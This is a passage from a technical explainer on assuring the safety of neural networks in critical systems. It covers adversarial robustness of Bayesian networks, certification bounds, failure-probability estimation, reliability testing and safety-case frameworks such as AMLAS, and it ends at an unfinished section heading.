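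Random guessing would score 10%, so the 40-step attack defeated every network. On the photographs, the Bayesian network looks almost twice as robust as the ordinary one after one step, but the difference disappears after 40 steps, so results from a weak attack can mislead. Perturbations this large might hide a modest advantage, but Feng and colleagues also tried smaller ones and found no significant difference.

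Following their advice on testing, an assessor can ask the developer to keep increasing the permitted change until the network fails. At half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so if the network still appears accurate at that size, the attack is broken. The developer should also check that the gradients have not dropped to zero, and attack a few sampled networks separately.

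### Whether the error bars give a warning

A network that is easy to fool could still be safe if it became uncertain whenever an attack fooled it. The system could then reject the most uncertain inputs and hand them to a person or a backup. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged that accuracy over all rejection rates. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a perfect detector of attacks scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst one 12.5%.

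On digits, an attack that targeted both accuracy and uncertainty reduced the score to between 17.5% and 27.3% for the three methods that need less computation. These networks assigned less uncertainty to the attacked images than to the clean ones, so the system would have rejected the clean images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2%, so it kept some ability to detect attacks, but it scored 41.3% on clothing. On photographs, targeting uncertainty as well made little difference for dropout and the function-based method, because an attack on accuracy alone had already reduced their scores to about 20%.

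An attacker can also start from an input that the network should reject. Feng and colleagues gave the digit classifiers pictures of clothing, altered to lower the classifiers' uncertainty. Before the alteration, the scores were about 84% for all four methods. Afterwards, they were 47% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and between 15% and 20% for the methods that need less computation. Higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a network resists deliberate tampering.

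### Two kinds of robustness to certify

Failed attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, so some researchers have extended formal verification to Bayesian networks. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane et al., 2023) distinguishes two properties, both defined in terms of a region R of permitted inputs and a set S of safe outputs.

Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network stays safe over the whole region:

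P_safe = P(f_w(x) ∈ S for every x in R)

Here f_w is the network with weights w. Zhao's measure of the same name concerns random disturbances to the input of one fixed network. In the Bayesian definition only the weights are random, and each sampled network has to withstand the worst input in R.

A classifier has decision robustness if, for every x in R, the right class has the highest probability after averaging predictions over the posterior. It is the relevant property when the system acts on that average. If the developer instead installs a single network drawn from the posterior, the relevant measure is probabilistic robustness.

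Suppose that the posterior consists of five equally weighted networks and there are two classes. The lowest probabilities that the networks give to the right class anywhere in R are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Four of the five stay above 0.5, so probabilistic robustness is 0.8. The average of the five worst cases is

(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 5 = 0.48

This is a lower bound on the averaged probability. Because it is below 0.5, it cannot certify the decision, but the decision may still be robust. The five worst cases may occur at different inputs. If the other four networks give 0.7 at the input where the fifth gives 0, the average there is 0.56. With more than two classes, even 0.48 could be the highest probability.

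A decision can also be certified when probabilistic robustness is low. If the worst cases are 1, 1, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45, probabilistic robustness is only 0.4, but the averaged bound is 0.67, so the decision is certified.

### How the bounds work

One way to estimate probabilistic robustness is to sample networks from the posterior and verify each with an ordinary verifier. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and uses a standard formula to decide how many networks to sample. An estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence requires 738 networks, each verified separately. The paper's method needs fewer networks when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The result is still statistical and has a small chance of being wrong.

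Wicker and colleagues instead calculate bounds that hold with certainty for the given posterior. To find a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a chosen margin.
3. Pass the ranges of the inputs and the weights through the network together, layer by layer.
4. If every output in the resulting range is safe, every network in the box is safe, so add the box's posterior probability to the total.
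5. Repeat with new boxes, making sure that no probability is counted twice.

Step 3 differs from ordinary verification because the weights vary as well as the inputs. If a weight lies between −1 and 2 and its input between 3 and 4, their product lies between −4 and 8, because its extremes occur at the ends of the two ranges. Adding up such ranges is fast but overestimates the range of possible outputs. A slower version uses linear bounds instead of fixed limits, and these are usually tighter. Boxes of weights in which every network is certain to fail give an upper bound on probabilistic robustness.

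For decision robustness, the method multiplies each box's probability by the lowest probability that any network in the box gives to the right class:

lower bound = Σᵢ P(Jᵢ) × min p_c(x; w), over x in R and w in Jᵢ

Here Jᵢ is a box, c is the correct class and p_c is the probability that a network assigns to c. Any part of the posterior outside the boxes counts as zero. When the posterior is a finite list of networks from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, each box shrinks to a single network, as in the five-network example.

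### What the certificates have covered

The networks in the study by Wicker and colleagues were small, and the larger ones took longer to certify:

| Task | Size of each network | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 125 hidden units | 0.5 seconds |
| Predicting a power plant's output | 100 hidden units | 1.5 seconds |
| Predicting the strength of concrete | 100 hidden units | 1.7 seconds |
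| Recognising handwritten digits | 128 hidden units | 25 seconds |
| Telling two traffic signs apart | 471,000 parameters | 34 seconds |

The aircraft system consisted of 40 networks. Wicker and colleagues divided its entire input space into 1.8 million regions and calculated both bounds for each, which took 61 hours. They reported that the posterior probability of safety was above 0.98 in 74% of the regions and below 0.05 in about 21%. In most of the rest, it fell between these limits. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its advice was correct but not robust. Advice to turn sharply had the smallest share of certified regions, little more than half, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of it.

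For decision robustness on the same task, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 0.08 with variational training and 0.11 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where the largest gap was 0.72. A gap of 0.08 rarely matters when the lower bound is 0.9, but it can prevent a decision when the lower bound is near 0.5.

With ordinary Bayesian training, the traffic sign network reached 98% accuracy, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify its robustness on a single image. With a training method that rewards robustness, they certified 54% of 250 test images against changes of 2/255 per pixel, but accuracy fell to 72%, which they do not consider good enough for deployment.

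They also used the bounds to certify uncertainty, showing that for 398 of 400 images of random noise, no permitted change could raise the traffic sign network's confidence above 0.55. The result addresses the kind of attack that defeated the error bars in the tests by Feng and colleagues, but only for small changes and for a network that was often wrong about real signs.

The box sizes reported for the variational results do not match the reported probability. The margin reported for the aircraft networks, 2.5 standard deviations, contains 98.8% of the distribution of one weight, but only about four millionths of the posterior over 1,000 independent weights. Wicker and colleagues give these networks roughly 5,000 weights, and a box that held 98% of the posterior over that many would need a margin of about 4.6 standard deviations. Five boxes with the reported margin could not add up to a probability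 of 0.98, so either the margin or the calculation must differ from the description. An assessor should ask for the total probability of the boxes before relying on such a certificate. The problem does not arise with a finite list of sampled networks, because the boxes then cover the whole list.

Larger networks are harder to certify. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number of boxes has to grow with the square of the number of hidden units to keep the same precision, and the ranges widen with every layer.

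### A certificate for the wrong posterior

Every certificate applies to a chosen region and to the posterior the developer supplied. The region limits the certificate as it would an ordinary local proof. The posterior adds a further limit because, for most networks, it only approximates the true posterior.

Suppose the output in the two-sensor example must move by no more than 1 when one sensor reads up to 1 too high and the other reads too low by the same amount. The output moves furthest when both errors are 1, by w₁ − w₂. With α = 1, this difference has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 1.40 under the exact posterior, so probabilistic robustness is 0.51. An approximation that treats the weights as independent gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.14, which raises probabilistic robustness above 0.99999. Both calculations are correct for the posterior they use, but a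 developer who certified the approximation would report near certainty even though almost half of the networks drawn from the exact posterior would break the requirement.

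## Deriving a failure probability for a network

A developer who claims a safety integrity level for a network needs a failure probability. The developer can calculate it from the network's error bars, or run the network on many realistic inputs and count the failures. Fischer proposed the calculation in 1997, in the second year of Aston University's project with Lloyd's Register. By then the project had tested its assessment guidelines on two real applications, and what happened to the error bars in those tests is directly relevant to his proposal.

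### The sleep monitor and the engine controller

The guidelines had to suit software assessors who were not neural network specialists. According to Nabney and colleagues, they require assessors to check, as for ordinary software, both that the developers worked in a controlled and planned way and that the product passed its tests and met its specification. Because the data determine what the network does, developers must control data sets as strictly as other project documents. They must also record the random seeds used to start the training and split the data, so that others can repeat the experiments.

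One case study was Questar, a commercial sleep monitor that Oxford University developed with Oxford Instruments. It reads the electrical activity of the brain and gives a wakefulness score between −1 and 1 for every second of the night. Questar analyses a whole night in ten seconds, whereas an expert scoring 30-second stretches by hand needs about an hour. Its developers tested it on 7,200 samples and in clinical use, and the assessors commended them for this testing.

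However, the confidence intervals were unreliable on new data, even though the scores agreed with experts' analyses. Questar also did not monitor for novelty, and it tended to class novel data as wakefulness. This tendency may come from its radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds to inputs near a stored centre. In the common Gaussian version, all the hidden units are close to zero for an input far from every centre, so all such inputs get nearly the same output. A clinician who uses the score as a diagnostic aid may notice that something is wrong, but a device meant to detect a driver falling asleep would be dangerous if it wrongly classed the driver as awake.

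The other case study was an early prototype for an engine management system. Engineers normally find the best ignition timing and fuel volume through lengthy experiments, store the results in sparsely filled tables and interpolate linearly between them. The project aimed to replace the interpolation with a network. Its team had explored error bars thoroughly, but had assumed Gaussian noise of constant variance without checking this assumption.

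Neither specification contained quantitative performance targets, so there was no agreed definition of failure on which to base a failure probability. Nabney and colleagues still concluded that assessors could validate a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software, and they named safety integrity levels as a subject for further work.

### Fischer's integral

Fischer considers a network that estimates some quantity t, such as a temperature, in equipment that fails when t exceeds a boundary t_F. For each input x, the network gives a Gaussian distribution for t, centred on its prediction and as wide as its error bar implies. The probability of failure is then the chance of crossing the boundary, averaged over the inputs:

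P(failure) = ∫ P(t > t_F | x) p(x) dx

p(x) is the density of the inputs, which Fischer expects to estimate with a mixture model, a sum of simple distributions fitted to the data. The integral has as many dimensions as the network has inputs, so he estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling. He chooses points uniformly at random from the input space, averages the product of p(x) and the chance of crossing over them, and multiplies by the volume of the space. Drawing the points from p(x) and averaging only the chance of crossing is usually quicker, because evenly spread points mostly land where p(x) is almost zero.

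Suppose that the boundary is five standard deviations above the prediction for 99% of inputs, but only three for the other 1%. The Gaussian chances of crossing are 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.35 × 10⁻³, so

P(failure) ≈ 0.99 × 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 1.35 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

This failure probability is within the level 4 band, and the rare inputs contribute 98% of it. If they make up 10% of inputs in service instead of 1%, it rises to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the level 3 band.

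Fischer defines a failure as undetected when the true value is beyond the boundary but the whole error bar is on the safe side, and he counts only these failures. The integral also includes inputs whose error bars reach the boundary, where the system would have had a warning. An assessor who wants only the undetected failures should leave those inputs out. This changes nothing in the example, because a 95% error bar extends only 1.96 standard deviations and so doesn't reach the boundary.

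Fischer concludes that neural network software can be given a failure rate that is better founded than the usual estimates for conventional software. He admits that no method of computing error bars covers every source of error, and that all the methods assume training data without gaps, conflicts or excessive noise. He responds that developers can deal with those faults in the data before they compute the error bars.

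### How much the tail can change

If a boundary is 4 reported standard deviations from the prediction, the Gaussian tail beyond it is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the true standard deviation is 1.25 times the reported one, the boundary is only 3.2 standard deviations away and the tail is 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 22 times as large. An error bar that is 20% too short therefore makes a level 3 network look like level 4. Errors of that size are not unusual. In the two-sensor example, treating the weights as independent made the error bar ten times too narrow when the sensors disagreed.

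If every error bar were 20% too short, a few hundred held-back examples would reveal it, because the 95% error bars would contain only 88% of the true values. The check fails if the fault is confined to a region with little data. It also fails if the width is right but the distribution isn't Gaussian. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a Gaussian but produces large errors more often, shows how badly:

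| True distribution of errors | Inside the 95% error bar | Beyond 4 reported standard deviations | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width as reported | 95% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| Gaussian, 1.25 times as wide | 88% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| Student's t, width as reported | 94.7% | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2 |

If the errors follow a Student's t distribution, the Gaussian error bars pass an ordinary calibration test almost perfectly, yet the failure probability calculated from the Gaussian is 56 times too low. To check the tail directly, a developer would have to observe tens of thousands of errors. With that much representative data, the developer could count how often the network fails and would not need the Gaussian.

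Another problem is that Fischer's model estimates the density p(x) from the available data, so p(x) is close to zero for the kind of input that the data lack. Such inputs contribute almost nothing to the integral, however wide their error bars are. In Questar, for instance, the novel recordings that tended to be classed as wakefulness would hardly have affected the integral.

So Fischer's conclusion is correct only in the sense that the calculation always returns a number. A developer can use the integral to find the inputs that contribute most to the risk and test them more heavily. But the integral can't support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ unless someone has checked the error bars that far into the tail.

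### Counting failures in testing

Let p be the unknown probability that the network fails on a demand. If demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a prior distribution π(p) for the failure probability and updates it after the test. The confidence that p is no greater than some limit b is then, in the form given by *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022),

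P(p ≤ b | n successes) = ∫₀ᵇ (1 − p)ⁿ π(p) dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ π(p) dp

This method applies Bayesian inference to the failure rate and does not require the neural network to be Bayesian. It works without access to the network's weights and does not use error bars.

With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the confidence that p is below b after n failure-free demands is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. About 30,000 failure-free demands support a limit of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, enough to reach the level 4 band. A limit of 10⁻³ requires about 3,000 demands, and 10⁻⁵ requires about 300,000.

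The test demands must follow the operational profile. Suppose the insulin pump's network gives a dangerous dose one time in ten to patients who take a certain drug, and makes no other errors. If those patients account for 0.05% of the test demands, the failure probability in the test is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the network has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. If they account for 5% of demands in service, the failure probability there is 5 × 10⁻³, fifty times the limit the test appeared to establish.

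The independence assumption is just as easy to violate. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 of them in under 17 minutes, but successive pictures are nearly identical, so a failure-free run of that length does not amount to 30,000 independent trials. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, reported a belief that the effect of such dependence is negligible when failures are rare or absent, but asked for more study. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite later work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

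Someone also has to recognise every failure. For the pump, this means knowing the right dose on each of the 30,000 occasions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a uniform prior, even though it looks neutral. It implies, for example, a 50% chance that the network fails on more than half of all demands. An assessor may have good reasons to believe something about p without being able to specify a full distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior. The assessor states one or two beliefs, and the method calculates the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with them would give.

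Zhao and colleagues built their 2020 safety framework for deep networks on this method. They list four kinds of partial prior:

- an upper limit on the average value of p;
- a stated confidence that p is below a given value;
- a stated confidence that p is exactly zero;
- a lower limit on the probability of passing a given number of tests.

Suppose that an assessor has confidence θ that p is at most 10⁻⁵ and has no other belief about it. The aim is 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴. The worst-case prior puts the favourable probability, θ, at exactly 10⁻⁵, the least reliable value that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above 10⁻⁴, where the claim is false but the network is most likely to survive the test anyway. After n successes,

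confidence = θ(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / (θ(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ)

Solving for 95% gives the number of demands:

| Prior confidence that p ≤ 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

Good earlier evidence can therefore cut the number of tests by nearly three-quarters compared with the uniform prior, while weak evidence nearly doubles it. With no prior confidence, the worst-case prior puts all its probability just above 10⁻⁴, and no number of successful tests is enough. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, so the prior confidence θ requires at least as much scrutiny as the test results.

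Zhao and colleagues suggest that θ could come from robustness verification. In their one-dimensional illustration, a verifier proves that the network's answer stays constant within some distance of each known input. If the answers in these regions are right and service inputs are spread evenly, the error rate can't exceed the share of the line outside the regions. The assessor then sets θ below 1 to allow for faults in the verifier and for neighbouring inputs whose correct answers differ. This could work for a network with a few physical inputs, but for images the proven regions cover so little of the input space that the uncovered share is practically 100%. Fischer's integral could also supply a partial prior, provided the assessor acknowledges how little confidence it deserves.

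In the framework, Zhao and colleagues also try to derive prior confidence from the quality of data collection, design and training by matching each activity to the part of the error it should reduce. They acknowledge that nobody has established a quantitative link for most of these activities, and expect expert judgement to fill the gap.

The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed as well as on the beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst-case prior for one claim to assess another gives overly optimistic results. With θ = 90% in the example above, after 1,000 successes, the worst-case prior for the confidence claim gives an average failure probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The worst-case prior for the average puts the remaining 10% near 10⁻³ and gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁵.

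### When a test fails

Developers who find a failure usually fix the fault and start the test again from zero. Salako and Muhammad recall a more cautious rule from 1997, due to Littlewood and Wright: keep the failure in the record, keep the earlier successes, and assume that the fix made no difference. They calculated the total number of demands that this rule requires before the next 46 demands have a 99.01% probability of succeeding:

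| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Both columns start from the same partial beliefs. The worst-case prior keeps the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p (below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴), but can place each probability anywhere within its range. With no failures, it puts 99.99% of the belief near p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A network with that failure probability has a fair chance of a long run without failures and can still fail later. The tenfold difference in the top row comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior within the ranges, for which the assessor had no evidence.

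With some partial priors, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes follow. This happens when the assessor states only one division of the range of p, such as 90% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁴. That belief is consistent with a prior that puts 90% at p = 0 and 10% close to p = 1, and a failure rules out p = 0, leaving only the value close to 1. Salako and Muhammad defend this result against the complaint that it is too conservative, because it shows what the stated beliefs leave open. The assessor can avoid it by finding grounds for a further belief, for instance that p is very unlikely to exceed 10⁻².

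### Weighting local robustness by use

Ordinary testing tries each input once and ignores what happens close by. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined the operational profile with tests of local robustness. Their method divides the input space into m small cells and calculates

failure probability = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

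where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The steps are:

1. Find the shortest distance between two known inputs with different correct answers, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have a single correct answer.
2. Estimate Opᵢ from data that represent service. These data don't need labels.
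3. Take the correct answer for each cell from the labelled data inside it. If the cell is empty, use the answer that the network itself gives most often there.
4. Run the network on random inputs from each cell to estimate λᵢ, then add up the products.

λᵢ differs from plain robustness because it requires correct answers. A broader measure, which Zhao calls total statistical robustness, averages over the input distribution in the same way but compares the network's answer for each disturbed input with its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

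Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square, including a challenge set by Siemens that needed 62,500 cells, and on two standard image sets:

| Data | Error on test data | Average of λᵢ | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
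| Small photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting made a large difference for the digits, where the network was more reliable on common inputs than on rare ones. In the Siemens set, the errors lay near the class boundary, where inputs were also most frequent, so weighting raised the estimate.

The results for the sparse points are hard to accept. The method assumes that the data are representative of the inputs the network will meet in service. If they are, the test error of 8% directly estimates the failure probability, but the method's estimate is a tenth of that. Step 3 probably explains much of the gap. If the network is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, step 3 treats its answer as correct and λᵢ is zero. Zhao and colleagues call this a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

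The published confidence limits also look too tight. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the printed limits match adding 1.96 variances. If the variances are correct, the upper limit should be 0.88% instead of 0.49% for the Siemens data, and 1.6% instead of 0.83% for the sparse points. Both corrected limits are still below the test error.

For the images, there would have been far too many cells to test. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided up that smaller space and tested only the cells most likely to occur in service, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At the reported speeds, this took about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs, and it gave no confidence limits. None of the five networks would reach level 3, and the one for photographs does not reach even level 1, but these were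 demonstrations and the networks were not built for safety.

The operational profile can also direct the search for faults. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers who ignore it waste effort on adversarial examples that would almost never occur in service. A search for likely failures helps the developer repair the network, but the number of failures found is not an estimate of p, because the search does not sample inputs at the rate they occur in service.

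### The limits of testing

Civil aviation commonly aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate by testing, at 95% confidence, takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that no statistical method can quantify the reliability of conventional software at this level. It also finds that models that extrapolate from how quickly developers find and fix faults don't avoid the problem.

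Butler and Finelli also reject redundancy as a way around this problem. Two independent networks that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million. But if the second network fails in 1% of the cases where the first does, perhaps because the same foggy pictures are hard for both, they fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates, because joint failures are too rare to count. The objection is at least as strong for networks trained on the same data.

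Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only to a limited extent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the requirements for critical software often exceed what engineers can demonstrate, even where they might be able to achieve them. Under conservative inference, if an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the software fails at most once per billion hours, 10,000 failure-free hours can raise the guaranteed confidence only to 90.0001%. Almost all the support for the claim comes from the prior, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge this about their own method.

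According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating level 4 software, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case and helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, but is unlikely to be practical in every case.

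These objections are decisive against a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ but much weaker against one of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, which a few thousand or tens of thousands of good tests can support. A developer who needs 10⁻⁹ has to get it from the design of the whole system, for instance by adding a simple backup that limits what the network can do. In 2025, Zhao still considered it an open question how to rigorously derive a claim about the system from robustness estimates for the network, and called for complete case studies.

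### Retraining

A count of successes applies only to the set of weights that produced it. Nabney and colleagues include retraining in the normal life of a network, because the process it models may change, but retraining produces a different network and the count must start again. With a uniform prior, a network that handles 1,000 demands a day needs 30 days without a failure after each retraining to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. If the developer retrains it every week, it can never accumulate enough evidence. The F-15 network adjusted its weights 80 times a second, so it had no fixed failure probability to estimate.

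Littlewood and Wright's rule of assuming that a fix made no difference is cautious for conventional software, where a programmer typically changes a few lines and can check what they affect. It isn't clearly cautious for retraining, which can change every weight and introduce errors on inputs that the old network handled correctly. Zhao and colleagues point to an extension of conservative inference that allows the failure probability to change, using a joint prior over the old and new systems. The old network's record then provides some evidence about the new one, but the assessor has to justify a belief about how likely the new network is to be worse.

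A classifier's developer can instead run the new network on the recorded demands. This takes little time and is valid as long as the developer didn't use those demands to train the network or to choose between candidate networks. The pump's developer can't rely on this method, because each dose affects the patient's later glucose readings. The recorded readings followed the old network's doses, and they would have been different if a new network had given different doses.

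## Using the results in a safety argument

To see where each kind of result belongs in a safety argument, suppose a controller heats a chemical vessel in which no permanent sensor survives at the core. A neural network estimates the core temperature from the readings of three redundant sensors in the vessel wall and the speed of the stirrer. At normal stirring speed the wall is as hot as the core, but when the stirrer slows, the core becomes hotter than the wall. The controller adjusts the heater to hold the network's estimate at 200 °C. The vessel weakens above 220 °C, so the estimate must never be more than 20 °C too low.

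The claim that the vessel will not overheat requires both that 20 °C is the right limit in all operating conditions and that the network stays within it. Sensitivity analysis and Bayesian methods provide evidence only about the second. If high pressure weakens the vessel at 210 °C, the vessel can still fail even if the network always meets its requirement.

The second claim needs at least four supporting claims:

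| Claim about the network | Result that supports it | Assumption that could defeat it | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses appropriate inputs | Total-effect indices for each input | The data include the conditions in which each input matters | Tests at every stirrer speed in the hazard analysis |
| It tolerates the failure of one sensor | Derivatives multiplied by the size of each fault | The response stays linear and sensors fail separately | Simulated faults with the controller running |
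| It flags unfamiliar inputs | Distance from the training data, with the error bar as a second signal | Every dangerous condition changes the inputs | Trials of dangerous conditions, and a tested response to the flag |
| It fails rarely enough | Bayesian estimate from failure-free hours | The trial resembles service and someone notices every failure | A temporary probe in the core, over a period that includes ageing |

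### Testing the four claims

The total-effect indices would probably show that the wall sensors account for nearly all the variation in the estimate, which looks reasonable for a thermometer. But if the stirrer ran at almost the same speed throughout the recorded data, the index for stirrer speed would be close to zero whether or not the network had learned to use it. Bayesian regularisation would also have shrunk the weights on that input, as it did for the fire alarm that never sounded. If the stirrer then stops and the core becomes 30 °C hotter than the wall, a network that ignores stirrer speed gives an estimate 30 °C too low.

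For the second claim, suppose that the derivatives of the estimate with respect to the three sensors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the response is linear. The controller makes a fault worse than the derivatives alone suggest, because it responds to a low estimate by adding heat:

| Sensor | Derivative | Downward drift that brings the core to 220 °C | Core temperature if the sensor fails and reads 20 °C |
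|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 °C | 380 °C |
| 2 | 0.3 | 67 °C | 277 °C |
| 3 | 0.2 | 100 °C | 245 °C |

The network tolerates moderate drift but not a broken wire in any sensor, assuming the heater can reach the resulting temperatures. If sensor 3 reads 20 °C while the core is at 200 °C, the estimate drops by 36 °C. The controller then heats the vessel until the estimate returns to 200 °C, by which time the core is 45 °C too hot. A test on recorded data would understate the problem because it would not include the controller's response to the wrong estimate.

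Changing the design is better than collecting more evidence here. A few lines of conventional code can pass the network the middle of the three sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the middle reading stays within the range of the two healthy ones, which an assessor can confirm by reading the code, so the network no longer has to tolerate the failure of a single sensor.

No analysis of the network can fully support the third claim, because the sensors can be wrong while their readings look normal. A deposit on the vessel wall could make all three sensors read 25 °C too low. The controller would then hold their readings at the usual 200 °C while the core was at 225 °C. Because the inputs would look familiar, their distance from the training data would be small and the error bar narrow. Detecting the deposit requires another measurement, such as the heater power needed to hold the temperature.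 False alarms also have to be rare enough for operators to take the flag seriously. If readings are taken once a second and the flag wrongly marks 0.1% of them, it raises about 86 false alarms a day.

If the target for the fourth claim is at most one dangerous estimate in 10,000 hours, supporting it at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days on ten vessels. However, ten new vessels observed for four months would not reveal a deposit that takes a year to form. The test also needs a temporary probe in the core, because nobody would notice a failure without one.

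### Recording what could defeat a claim

Safety engineers use "defeater" for anything that weakens or invalidates a claim, such as the assumptions in the third column of the first table. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that developers document defeaters inconsistently. It derives 16 criteria for a good record and turns them into a standard card, which covers who found the problem, when and how, which part of the system it affects, what the developer did about it and what risk remains.

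A card for the wall deposit might require a check with a temporary probe every three months and record the remaining risk that a deposit forms between checks. It would also state what should prompt a reassessment, such as a change of raw material. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two case studies but have not yet tested them with users, so it is unclear whether they lead to better safety cases or only to more paperwork.

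### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, set out four things that a safety case should establish about a network:

- The function it has learned matches the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

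Kurd and Kelly base the criteria on the network itself because they consider a record of good development practice insufficient. They treat the third criterion as optional, depending on the application. They also suggest letting the network learn during development but not in service, so that later changes don't invalidate the argument.

Kurd and Kelly judge that sensitivity analysis is not enough for the first criterion, because it measures outputs for chosen inputs and leaves the network a black box. They make the same objection to error bars. They would prefer an architecture in which engineers can state what each parameter means, so that they can do hazard analysis on the network's internal parts. This standard is demanding, and formal verification has since weakened the case for it. Formal verification can prove a limit on the output from the weights, even if no one can say what a particular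 weight means. But the proof covers only the stated property, so it supports the fourth criterion better than the first.

Kurd and Kelly count an input as faulty if it lies outside the specified input set, so that set needs to be defined carefully. If sensor 1 in the vessel drifts from 200 to 160 °C, its reading is still one that occurs at every start-up, so the drift would not count as a fault under a specification that only lists a range for each sensor. The specification also has to define which combinations of readings are allowed, including how far the sensors may disagree.

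### The AMLAS process

Kurd and Kelly state what to establish but give little detail on how to do it. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is a fuller process that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It supplies safety case patterns, which are reusable outlines of an argument, for six stages of development. For the vessel, the stages would work like this:

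1. Scoping takes the 20 °C limit from the hazard analysis of the whole system and assigns it to the network.
2. Requirements turn that limit into testable statements about performance and robustness, such as the permitted error at each stirrer speed.
3. Data management shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Model learning justifies the choice of network and training method. A developer who used Bayesian regularisation would report α and γ here.
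5. Verification tests the trained network on independent data. The sensitivity results and simulated faults belong mainly here.
6. Deployment shows that the network still meets its requirements inside the real system, with its monitors and its response to flagged inputs.

AMLAS has separate stages for requirements and data, which makes it harder for a developer to present a good sensitivity score as if it settled questions about either. But AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as its starting point, so if the hazard analysis omitted the stirrer failure, every later stage could succeed without anyone testing for it.

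### The automated-parking study

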